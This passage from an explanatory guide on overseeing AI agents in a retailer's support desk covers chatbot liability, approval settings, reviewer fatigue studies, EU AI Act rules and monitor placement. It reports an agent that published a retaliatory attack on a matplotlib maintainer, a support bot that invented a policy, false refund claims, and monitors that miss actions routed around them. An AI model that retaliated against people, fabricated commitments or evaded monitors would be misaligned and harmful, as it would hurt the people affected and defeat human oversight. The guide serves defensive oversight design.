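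The legal doctrine for that expectation is apparent authority. A business is bound by what someone does on its behalf if the business's own conduct made outsiders reasonably believe that this person had the power to do it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, applies the doctrine to chatbots. Its main argument is that the business can prevent harm to consumers most easily, because it chooses to use the chatbot and sets its procedures. *Moffatt* did not go that far. Rivers awarded compensation for the loss from a misleading statement, without finding that the chatbot had made a contract.

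*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), gives guidance to businesses whose agents answer customers or process refunds. Taylor Wessing (2026) summarises it as making the business responsible for what its agents do, even if another company designed them. The guidance is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but the consumer law behind it is. According to Ashurst's *Free agent?*, the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for misleading practices, whether a person or an AI system misled the customer.

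### Separating information from commitments

The retailer can avoid most of these problems by not letting the model write commitments, which are statements that the retailer will do something or has done it, such as paying $40. Other statements only give information, such as where the parcel was on Monday. But information can have the same effect as a commitment. In *Moffatt*, the chatbot only described a policy, but the customer acted on the description and the airline had to pay. For this purpose, statements about what a customer is entitled to therefore count as commitments.

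The email about the lamp could look like this:

| Text in the email | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "I'm sorry your lamp never turned up, and that you stayed at home for it." | Model |
| "We have refunded $40.00 to the card you paid with." | Fixed sentence, with the amount from the payment service's confirmation |
| "The money should reach you within five working days." | Fixed sentence that the refunds manager has approved |
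| "If the parcel arrives after all, please let us know." | Fixed sentence |

The harness inserts the second sentence only after the payment service confirms the refund. If the payment service refuses, the harness inserts a different sentence telling the customer that an employee will look at her case. The email therefore cannot report a refund that never happened, which was the kind of false claim Sadon and colleagues found most often.

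For a question about policy, the model picks a paragraph from the published policy and the harness copies it word for word. If no paragraph fits, the ticket goes to an employee. The model may pick the wrong paragraph, such as the rules for damaged goods when a customer asks about a missing lamp. She will be annoyed, but the policy she receives is real and she can see that it doesn't answer her question. Under this arrangement, Cursor's support bot, Sam, could not have sent a made-up policy, because there was no published paragraph to copy.

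The model's own sentence still needs a check. Simple code can reject it if it contains a digit, a currency sign, a day of the week or a word such as "refund", "replacement" or "guarantee". This check is crude. It would reject "I'm sorry you waited 3 days" and accept "we'll make this right", which a customer might take for a promise. But a wrong rejection does little harm, because the harness can leave out the model's sentence and send the rest, so the customer still gets her answer, only without the apology.

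With this design, the emails will sound alike, and the model can't write its own explanation of an unusual case. These limits seem acceptable for a retailer whose tickets fall into a few types. A company that gives detailed technical help could not work this way and would have to restrict only statements about money, dates and rights.

### An agent that published an attack

A mistaken email reaches one customer, who can complain, but a published output can reach anyone. In February 2026, for example, an agent publicly posted an attack on a named person.

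Scott Shambaugh is one of the volunteer maintainers who decide which proposed changes go into matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An AI agent running in the OpenClaw harness, using an account called crabby-rathbun, proposed a small change to make the library faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was meant for human contributors. He explains in a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the project requires a person's involvement in new code and had set this task aside to teach beginners.

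According to the agent's log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), the agent then searched Shambaugh's record of contributions, wrote a post accusing him of hypocrisy and "gatekeeping", published it on its own website and linked to it under the closed proposal. All this took about two hours, including the work on the code. One of the lessons in the log is that "research is weaponizable". Willison (2026), an outside observer, also describes the agent answering the rejection with a link to its post.

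The operator later came forward in an anonymous statement, which The Shamblog reproduces. The operator said they had told the agent to run a website and blog often about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages from it. They said they usually replied to questions with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack and said they had not read the post before it appeared.

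Nobody has verified this account, and Shambaugh treats it with some caution. He puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. His evidence for autonomy includes 59 hours of activity, day and night, which The Shamblog documents, with the attack eight hours in. Which case is true matters less for oversight than it might seem, because software that required a second person's approval would have helped in all three, including the most likely one, in which no person read the post first.

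The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down", but also a crudely worded rule against being unpleasant. As at Replit, an instruction in the prompt did not prevent the action.

The post did some damage. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to the agent's post. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed quotations to him that an AI tool had invented. It withdrew the article and admitted the error. People had published that article, so putting a person in charge of publication doesn't reliably prevent such errors if that person doesn't check the text against its source.

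### Drafts, publishing rights and rate limits

The crabby-rathbun operator supervised the agent through its blog, so the public could read each post as soon as the operator could. If an agent instead saves its text as a draft that only employees can see, someone other than the agent decides whether to publish it.

This works only if the agent cannot publish on its own. The same command-line tools let the agent submit code, post comments and update its website. The retailer should give the agent an account that can write drafts, and keep the credential needed to publish them in a separate program or with the communications manager. This matters even for agents with no publishing task. A later section describes one such agent, an OpenAI model that posted to a public GitHub page.

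*Use and outputs*, from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment, describes an invented skincare shop that installs several AI tools from its web platform. The tools publish product descriptions with false claims about natural ingredients, post reviews under fake names, and give customers wrong information about refunds. The shop turns off automatic publishing and has a person review every description before it is published.

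The retailer's delay notices may not need full review. The permissions limit a notice to a region and a length of delay. With 50 regions and delays of one to seven days, only 350 notices are possible, and none can insult anyone or name a customer. The communications manager can approve the template once. A notice could still be false, but code can reduce that risk by requiring, for example, that at least 50 parcels in the region are more than a day late. Anything outside the template, such as an apology for a data breach, goes to the manager as a draft.

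The retailer already limits notices to 30 a day, but a fault could still publish all 30 within a minute, so the retailer also needs an hourly limit, perhaps five. An hourly limit would not have protected Shambaugh, because the harm came from a single post. Rate limits only contain repeated mistakes, so a workflow that can write freely about people also needs to save its output as drafts instead of publishing it directly.

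### Labels and Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Three of its duties bear on a workflow like the retailer's:

- The provider of a system that deals directly with people must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, at the latest when the first contact begins, unless this is obvious.
- The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark its output in a form that software can detect. Under the July amendment, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply.
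- A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty falls away if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Realistic fake images, audio and video need disclosure too, with lighter rules for art and satire.

A retailer that built its own support system may legally be the system's provider, so the first duty could fall on the retailer. A notice about late parcels from one shop is probably not a matter of public interest, but a notice about a dangerous product would be. For most companies, the maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

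Taylor Wessing reports that the CMA likewise advises businesses to consider a label where customers might otherwise think they are dealing with a person. Cursor added labels to its AI support emails after the incident, in which part of the anger came from "Sam" having looked like an employee.

A false statement can still do harm when it is labelled as automated. In *Moffatt*, both sides accepted that the customer had not been talking to an employee, and the airline still lost. A useful label also tells the reader what they can do. For example, a retailer's email could say, "An automated system wrote this email. Reply with the word PERSON to reach an employee." This costs the retailer no more than a bare notice and gives customers a way to report a strange answer.

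### Correcting what has gone out

Crabby-rathbun published an apology, but the attack stayed online, so someone who followed an old link would still have found only the accusation. A correction should appear where the mistake was, with a line explaining what has changed, and should also go to every channel that carried the original. If a delay notice named the wrong region, the retailer should correct that notice and publish a new one for the right region. Deleting the notice without explanation would leave customers who had seen it unsure which version to believe.

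Emails are harder to correct because the retailer cannot edit them after they are sent. When one customer reports a false statement, an employee can search the traces for every email with the same sentence and write to everyone who received it. If the statement promised something, the retailer also has to decide whether to honour it. If 30 customers were each told of a $10 voucher that doesn't exist, paying all of them costs $300, which is probably less than it would cost to argue with them. Air Canada told Moffatt it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. That update would have helped future customers but not those who had already booked.

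A hold queue, which briefly delays outputs before they are sent, makes some corrections unnecessary. A later section covers how long the delay should be.

### Whether the checks cancel the benefit

Managers often object that checking every message defeats the purpose of automating the work, but the arithmetic only partly supports them. The times below are assumptions chosen to fit the retailer's 10,000 tickets a day.

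| Arrangement | Employee hours a day |
|---|---|
| Employees answer every ticket, at six minutes each | 1,000 |
| An employee compares every email with the order record, at three minutes each | 500 |
| An employee skims every email, at one minute each | 167 |
| Narrower checks, as described above | about 61 |

Full checking would still halve the work. Skimming would be quicker but would miss most of the faults in this section, because Sam's email and the promise of a 90-day refund both read well. Customers would also have to wait for an employee to reach their email. A later section covers how carefully people review when they have a lot to approve.

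The 61 hours of human review cover 500 tickets that fit no template, which take 50 hours, and 58 fraud flags at ten minutes each. They also include 20 public notices at three minutes each, in case the communications manager prefers to read them all. Code checks everything else. This is consistent with MBIE's guidance, which ties the amount of human review to how reliable the system has proved and how much harm a wrong result would do.

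The estimate is most sensitive to the share of tickets that fit no template. It is 50 hours at 5% but would be 200 hours at 20%, which is more than skimming every email would take. The retailer should measure that share before it commits to the design, and write new templates for the most common tickets that don't fit one. Each template also needs an owner, because if the refund period changed on the policy page but not in the template, up to 2,000 emails a day would pass the checks with the same wrong promise in them.

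## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An employee who checked every refund and email before it went out could catch the mistakes that permissions and templates let through, but would see a long run of correct actions before each serious mistake. People in that position tend to stop paying attention. The retailer therefore has to decide which few actions need a person's approval.

### Five settings for an action

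A deployer can give each action one of five settings.

| Setting | What happens | Example from the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Software refuses the action, and nobody can approve it from inside the workflow | Changing the address on a customer's account |
| Approved beforehand | The action waits until a person approves it | A refund above $100 |
| Delayed | The action waits in a hold queue and goes ahead unless someone cancels it | An email to a customer |
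| Done and reported | The action takes effect at once, and a named person hears about it | A refund of up to $100 |
| Done and only recorded | The action takes effect at once and leaves an entry in the trace | Looking up an order |

When nobody responds, an action that needs approval doesn't happen, but a delayed action goes ahead. If the refunds manager is ill, for example, a refund that needs approval stays unpaid, while a delayed email still goes out. This makes approval safer, but it takes more staff time because someone has to be available all day.

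The choice depends on the map's ratings for reversibility, audience and value, and on whether a reviewer could tell a right action from a wrong one. The retailer can go through these steps for each action and stop at the first that applies:

1. If the workflow never needs the action, forbid it.
2. If one mistake could do serious harm that the retailer can't undo, have a person approve the action beforehand. If no reviewer could recognise the mistake from the available records, forbid the action or redesign it.
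3. If one mistake does limited harm but the retailer can't undo it, delay the action.
4. If the retailer can undo the action or afford the loss, carry it out and report it to the person who would correct it.
5. If the action changes nothing outside the workflow, record it.

The second half of step 2 is easy to skip. Suppose an employee has to approve barring a customer from refunds and sees only "fraud risk: 87%". She has no basis for disagreeing, so her approval adds no information. To make her review useful, the retailer would have to show her the customer's claims and the courier's records. Otherwise, it would have to give up the action.

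A delay also needs a way to reveal the mistake in time, such as an alert when hundreds of emails contain the same odd sentence. A report has to be short enough to read. The refunds manager would ignore 1,900 separate messages about small refunds but might read one daily list with the unusual ones at the top.

### The retailer's review load

| What a person approves | Actions a day | At 30 seconds each | At three minutes each |
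|---|---|---|---|
| Every outward action | 12,020 | 100 hours | 601 hours |
| All refunds and public notices | 2,020 | 17 hours | 101 hours |
| Refunds above $100 and public notices | 120 | 1 hour | 6 hours |

Reviewing every action at 30 seconds each would occupy more than 12 full-time employees. Under the rule above, people review only the 100 refunds above $100 and the 20 public notices, which takes one hour. Checking all 20 notices takes ten minutes, so there is little reason to skip them even though they already follow a template.

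Thirty seconds is enough to compare an amount with an order, but probably not to read the courier's notes. With only 120 actions to review, the retailer can spend three minutes on each.

The other 1,900 refunds go out without approval. If 1% of them are wrong, that is 19 a day, and the $100 cap limits the loss to $1,900. The loss would probably be closer to $700, because the 100 large refunds account for more than $10,000 of the day's $80,000, which leaves an average of less than $37 for the rest. Reviewing all 1,900 would take nearly 16 hours, so even reviewers who caught every error would save only about $44 per hour.

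The 1% is an assumption, and the retailer should replace it with a rate measured from a random sample of small refunds. If the rate were 5%, the limit on the daily loss would rise to $9,500, and a lower cap might make sense.

The cap also has to apply to the total refunded on each order. Otherwise the agent could refund a $150 chair in two payments of $75 without a person's approval.

### How often people notice a dangerous request

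The retailer's one hour of review is worthwhile only if reviewers notice mistakes. The best recent evidence comes from Claude Code, which can ask developers for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop looking closely at what they approve.

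A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would accept them too. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. They may pay more attention to plans, but plans may also contain more to disagree with.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

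Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers rejected only six that auto mode would have allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

The testers were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own code at risk. Anthropic also designed the study and was using it to justify a new default in its own product. But both figures come from people working in the same artificial conditions, so the low stakes alone do not explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

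Some developers avoid approval requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. A deployer that asks for too many approvals may therefore lead users to turn off the checks entirely.

### Replacing some approvals with a classifier

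Auto mode sorts actions by a rule similar to the one above. Claude Code reads files without any check. It also edits files inside the project without one, because developers can restore the old version. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking, then reconsiders more carefully only the actions it would block.

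| Test of the classifier | Quick check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful check makes the tool usable but lets through more dangerous actions. The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a developer who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let Claude overwrite its history.

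These tests used an earlier version than the experiment with 1,053 testers. The rates also depend heavily on which cases are tested. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81.0% of dangerous actions and blocked 19.8% of harmless ones.

Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Users can still forbid certain actions outright, and Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

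The retailer could not use such a classifier as is for refunds. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results that tools return, because those might contain injected instructions. It therefore could not check a refund against the courier's record, which the retailer's refund rule already does.

### When output grows faster than review

Even attentive reviewers have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews, had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer had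 doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have scrutinized the same amount of work as before and approved the extra work without really checking it.

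Under the lighter review, developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects and that their data cover one unusually enthusiastic company. The result would not carry over to a support desk, where mistakes are harder to reverse.

Two studies of open-source projects suggest that the company is not the only case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that human review tended to fall as signs of automation increased. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50% to below 30%. However, the gap in review rates between AI-assisted and other pull requests disappeared once the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so who submits the code may matter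 more than whether AI helped. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review.

He et al. advise companies to plan review capacity as carefully as output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. The retailer could limit its reviewer to 120 approvals a day. If a courier strike doubled the number of large refunds, any beyond the limit would wait or go to a second employee, so the reviewer wouldn't have to work twice as fast.

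### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It can affect someone who has only one decision to make, so a short queue does not prevent it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews decades of research on automation bias and describes two kinds of error. A person may follow advice that the evidence contradicts, as when an employee approves a refund although the courier recorded a delivery. A person may also miss a problem because the system gave no warning, as when the employee overlooks a wrong card number that the screen did not flag.

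Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. Training reduces such automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations of a recommendation can increase people's trust in it even when it is wrong. Having people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion has helped in experiments.

People also reject good advice. Green cites evidence that American judges often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, usually for the worse. So a reviewer who rejects many refunds isn't necessarily reviewing them well.

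### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Drawing on the research above, he argues that people can't reliably do what any of these rules expect, and that the rules can then make matters worse in two ways.

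Officials may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise reject because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. They can then blame that person when it fails. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man over a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. The chief had previously admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the people who chose such a system more responsible than those who used it.

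He proposes that an agency first have to justify using an algorithm at all, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification before the agency could use the algorithm.

The best reply is that the research shows how oversight fails under poor conditions, and does not show that it must fail. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point to cases in which operators did find a system's errors. They argue that an overseer can reduce risks if four conditions hold:

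- The person can change the outcome.
- The person knows enough about the situation and the available remedies.
- The person can stay attentive and act on a decision.
- The person wants to prevent the harm.

Anthropic's testers could reject the command, but many had probably stopped paying attention, and they had little reason to care about a test environment. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) similarly warn against adding a person to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses, and want regulators to consider what role that person is meant to play.

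This reply rebuts the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, which Green also qualifies. He accepts that better designs could probably improve oversight, and mentions an American child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But the reply does little to answer his point about blame and false reassurance, because a rule that only requires a person to be present guarantees none of the four conditions.

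His evidence also applies to some of the retailer's decisions better than others. Much of it concerns predictions whose answers nobody can look up, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A fraud rating is similar, but a reviewer considering a large refund can check whether the courier recorded a delivery.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers only high-risk systems, so it probably would not apply to the support desk. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

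- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every action. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a delay or a report might be enough for some actions. This flexibility is sensible because people review long queues badly.

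The list in Article 14 covers much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. The power to override or stop the system lets the overseer change the outcome, and the duties on understanding and interpretation give her the knowledge she needs. The provision on automation bias is the weakest, because it requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias. The studies in Green's review found that the bias persisted even when people had explicit instructions to verify the system.

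Article 14 also does not set a minimum time per decision or a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests cannot easily measure whether oversight is effective.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. With some exceptions for police, migration and border control, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Two inattentive reviewers would still miss most errors. If each caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, together they would catch about 25%, and fewer if they tended to miss the same ones.

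### What a reviewer must see

Suppose a customer's $150 chair never arrived and the agent requests a refund. If the screen shows only "Refund for missing parcel. Approve?", the reviewer has nothing to check. She needs four things to judge the request.

| What she needs | What the screen shows |
|---|---|
| The exact action | Refund $150.00 for one chair, to the card that paid for it |
| The source data | The order record, the courier's tracking entries, earlier refunds on the order, and the customer's own message |
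| The effect | The money leaves today, and the retailer can recover it only if the customer agrees |
| The alternative | Ask the courier to search for the parcel, offer a replacement, or refuse. If she does nothing, the refund waits |

The harness should fill in this screen from the tool call and the original records, because a summary by the model could repeat the mistake that led to the request. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. People can be persuaded too, so the retailer could hide the agent's reasoning until the reviewer has made a preliminary decision from the records.

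A reviewer's approval should cover only the action shown on the screen. If the agent changes a refund's amount or card after the reviewer approves it, the payment service should refuse the refund until the reviewer approves the new version.

She also needs to know what a suspicious refund looks like. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that people maintain this kind of competence by doing the work, which the AI now does for them. The retailer could have its reviewers decide a few tickets a day without seeing what the agent proposed. This would keep them in practice and provide an independent check on the agent.

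### Finding out whether approvals mean anything

Several signs suggest that reviewers are approving actions without checking them:

- They accept nearly everything within a few seconds.
- They spend as long on a $101 refund as on a $900 one.
- They rarely open the order or tracking record.
- They reject fewer actions late in a shift, or when the queue is long.
- They never ask a question or write a comment.

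None of these is proof. If 1% of large refunds are wrong, a perfect reviewer would still accept 99 out of 100. To tell her apart from someone who accepts everything, the retailer has to know which requests are wrong, and the simplest way is to plant some wrong requests.

1. Create requests with known errors, such as a refund for a chair that the courier delivered, a refund to the wrong card, or a notice that names the wrong region.
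2. Put two a day into the normal queue, at different times and in the same format as real requests.
3. Have the payment service and the website block the planted requests even if the reviewer approves them.
4. Record how many she rejects, and also how many correct requests she rejects. Otherwise someone who refused everything would get a perfect score.

After 30 days the retailer would have 60 results. If reviewers caught 48 of them, their true catch rate would probably be between 68% and 88%. That estimate is precise enough to distinguish a working review process from one with the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's experiment.

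The result also shows whether the review saves more money than it costs. Suppose one large refund a day is wrong and costs $150. Reviewers who catch 80% of these errors save $120 a day on average, but those who catch 13.6% save about $20, which may not cover the cost of their time.

The test covers only errors that someone thought to plant, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. Frequent planted errors may also keep reviewers more alert, so the score may overstate how well they would review without the test. The added alertness is useful and is a reason to keep the test running permanently.

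Managers should tell reviewers that the test exists and use it mainly to judge the process. A long queue or a screen without the courier's record may cause a poor score, and punishing the reviewer for it would shift the blame in the way Green describes. The retailer should fix those problems first and test again. If reviewers still miss most of the errors, the retailer should stop counting their approval as a safeguard, and lower the refund cap or take the action away from the agent.

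## Choosing where to place monitors

Under the rules in the previous section, a person approves only 120 of the retailer's 12,020 daily outward actions. Software called a monitor has to check the rest while the workflow runs. What a monitor can check depends on where it is placed. For example, a monitor on the connection to the provider can read everything the model writes, but it can't detect whether a payment went through.

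### The reference monitor

In 1972, James Anderson described the reference monitor in work on computer security for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A reference monitor sits between programs and whatever they try to use. Each time a program tries to read a file or run another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three conditions:

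- Every attempt goes through the monitor.
- The programs it checks cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Designers of monitors for agents still use these conditions. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a monitor that checks every tool call and decides without using a language model. Each decision is computed from a single piece of text, which makes the monitor easy to test. But it covers only tool calls, and agents that can run programs may also act in other ways.

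An AI workflow rarely has one place that meets all three conditions. The retailer's refunds go to the payment service, its emails to the mail server and its notices to the website, so none of these systems receives every action. The harness handles them all, but it is a large program that developers change often, and a check placed there would run alongside the software it has to restrain. The operating system under the harness handles every file and network connection, but it can't tell a refund from an order lookup if both are encrypted messages.

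*Tether* (2026) reports that many production harnesses have a second language model review commands before they run. This can help where an exact rule is impossible to write, but nobody can test such a reviewer completely. Anthropic's classifier, for example, let some dangerous actions through.

Even a verified monitor enforces only the rules people have written for it. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core has computer-checked proofs. Its users still have to trust the compiler, the descriptions of the tools, the classification of data sources and the process that issues approvals. If a company directory returns the wrong address, the monitor can follow its rule correctly and still let an email go to the wrong person.

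### Six positions for a monitor

| Position | What it can read | What it can refuse | Main cost | Current examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway, between the harness and the model | Prompts and the model's output, including requested tool calls | A request to the model, or an answer before it reaches the harness | Another copy of customers' messages to protect | LiteLLM, Lakera's Guard API |
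| Tool gateway, between the harness and its tools | The name, arguments and result of each tool call sent through it | Those tool calls | Developers have to connect every tool behind it | AWS's AgentCore Gateway, agentgateway |
| Harness | Tool calls and everything that has happened on the ticket | Any tool call the harness handles | Anyone who can change the harness can change the check | Permission modes in Claude Code and Gemini CLI |
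| Policy engine inside the harness's process | Arguments, and any labels the harness attaches to data | Any tool call the harness submits to it | Developers have to build it into each harness | Progent, FIDES, NeMo Guardrails |
| Operating system | File names, network addresses and which program started which | Opening a file, making a connection or starting a program | It runs on the agent's own machine and can't read purposes | ActPlane, gVisor |
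| Business system | The complete action and the live records | The action itself, whoever requests it | Each system needs its own rules | The retailer's payment service, mail server and website |

### Gateways

A model gateway is a good place to filter out card numbers, because every prompt passes through it, but a poor place to judge a refund, because a request for $40 looks the same whether or not the retailer has already paid. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a study of which actions monitors check, puts products that only forward traffic to a model in the same category as having no monitor. This seems slightly harsh, because a gateway could discard an answer that contains a forbidden tool call, although it can't control what the harness does afterwards.

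Suppliers sometimes acknowledge that their products don't cover every risk. Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage* compares the company's screening service with published lists of AI security risks, and one column, which a buyer should read first, shows which controls remain the customer's responsibility.

Tool gateways can apply exact rules to actions. AWS's AgentCore Gateway does this through a feature called Policy, which became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. An example policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* allows use of the refund tool only if the user is "John" and the amount is below $500.

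Cedar allows a call only if a rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The rules contain no loops, which makes them quick to run and fairly easy to analyse, according to HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a repost of an AWS article. They therefore partly meet Anderson's condition that people can verify the monitor.

The retailer could put its $100 cap in such a rule. Earlier refunds are harder to check because the tool call doesn't contain them. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that AWS lets customers run their own code before or after each call. This code could look up the refund record, but the payment service would still have to check again when it pays.

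Rules at a tool gateway can also use content filters. In Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, an engineer set up the gateway to get a score between 0 and 1 from AWS's filters and compare it with a threshold. The comparison is exact, but the score is an estimate, so such a rule is no more reliable than the filter.

AWS says its gateway runs outside the agent's code and evaluates every action that passes through it. Running outside that code protects the check from alteration, but the gateway can't check anything that takes another route.

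Connecting every tool to the gateway, and keeping new tools from bypassing it, is usually a much bigger burden than the delay from checking rules. Microsoft (2026) says the policy engine in its Agent Governance Toolkit completes 99% of checks in less than 0.1 milliseconds. At 0.1 milliseconds each, checking the retailer's 12,020 daily outward actions would take about 1.2 seconds in total, not counting network delay.

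The same product can occupy different positions. Toyoda and colleagues ran Microsoft's toolkit as a gateway, whereas *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, describes it as working within the Python software around the agent. The guide adds that the project's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers (isolated compartments on a computer) for protection at the operating-system level.

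Agents that other companies run are another gap in monitoring. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a system that checks every message to the agents it hosts. The system can also forward messages to agents elsewhere, but it can't check those agents' model calls, memory or tools. If the retailer used a payment company's agent to handle refunds, the retailer's gateway would record the request but not what the agent did next.

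### The harness and the operating system

The harness has access to the agent's current ticket and past actions, so it can enforce rules such as one email per ticket. A policy engine inside the same process can also apply rules based on where data came from, as FIDES does. Toyoda and colleagues list tool names among the things such an engine can't read, but they put Progent in this category even though it selects its rules by tool name. What an engine can read therefore seems to depend on what the harness passes to it.

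A check inside the harness is convenient, but a developer who updates the harness may remove the check without noticing. An intruder who takes over the process would also control both the agent and its monitor.

An operating-system monitor works in or near the kernel, the central part of the operating system, which programs must go through to access files and network connections. It therefore doesn't rely on the harness. Toyoda and colleagues could load one such monitor, ActPlane, on only one of the three Linux kernels they tried, so a deployer may have to hold back system updates to keep a monitor like this running.

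The larger problem is that the kernel's records don't capture what an action means. They might show that a program connected to the payment service's address, but not that it requested a $40 refund for a lamp. *Tether* tries to recover some of this meaning for agents that use a command line. It traces the requests a command makes to the operating system and infers simpler actions from them, such as "read", "copy" or "upload". Software can then apply rules to those actions. The inference could be wrong, whereas a rule applied to a clearly labelled refund request doesn't need one.

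### The business system

Every refund has to go through the payment service, whichever program or employee requests it. It can also check the live record of earlier refunds and block a payment directly. Railway's API was in a similar position at PocketOS.

The retailer still needs some checks in the harness, where information about the whole ticket is available. The payment service can't detect whether a sentence in a customer's ticket led the agent to request the refund, and it can't prevent a false promise in an email. The mail server can't determine whether the refund went through unless other software provides that information.

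### Observing, refusing and holding

A monitor may receive every action and still be unable to stop any of them. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) distinguishes observation events, which report activity, from decision events, which hold an operation until the monitor has decided. A tool request marked "before" in a log may look like a decision event, but if the connection is set up only for observation, the request goes ahead without waiting for the monitor.

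*Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds actions at the edge of the agent's machine. A monitor that can only release or refuse an action must decide at once, often without enough information, so it will either block legitimate work or let some attacks through. Holding the action allows a later check before it takes effect. *Kairos* argues that holding actions is also more efficient when violations are rare, as they probably are for an agent that mostly does what its user wants.

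When the monitor refuses a held action, it also has to notify the agent, or the agent will continue as if the action had happened. Sadon and colleagues' results show that notifying the agent may not be enough, so the retailer still needs to base its refund emails on the payment service's confirmation.

### Measuring coverage with guardscope

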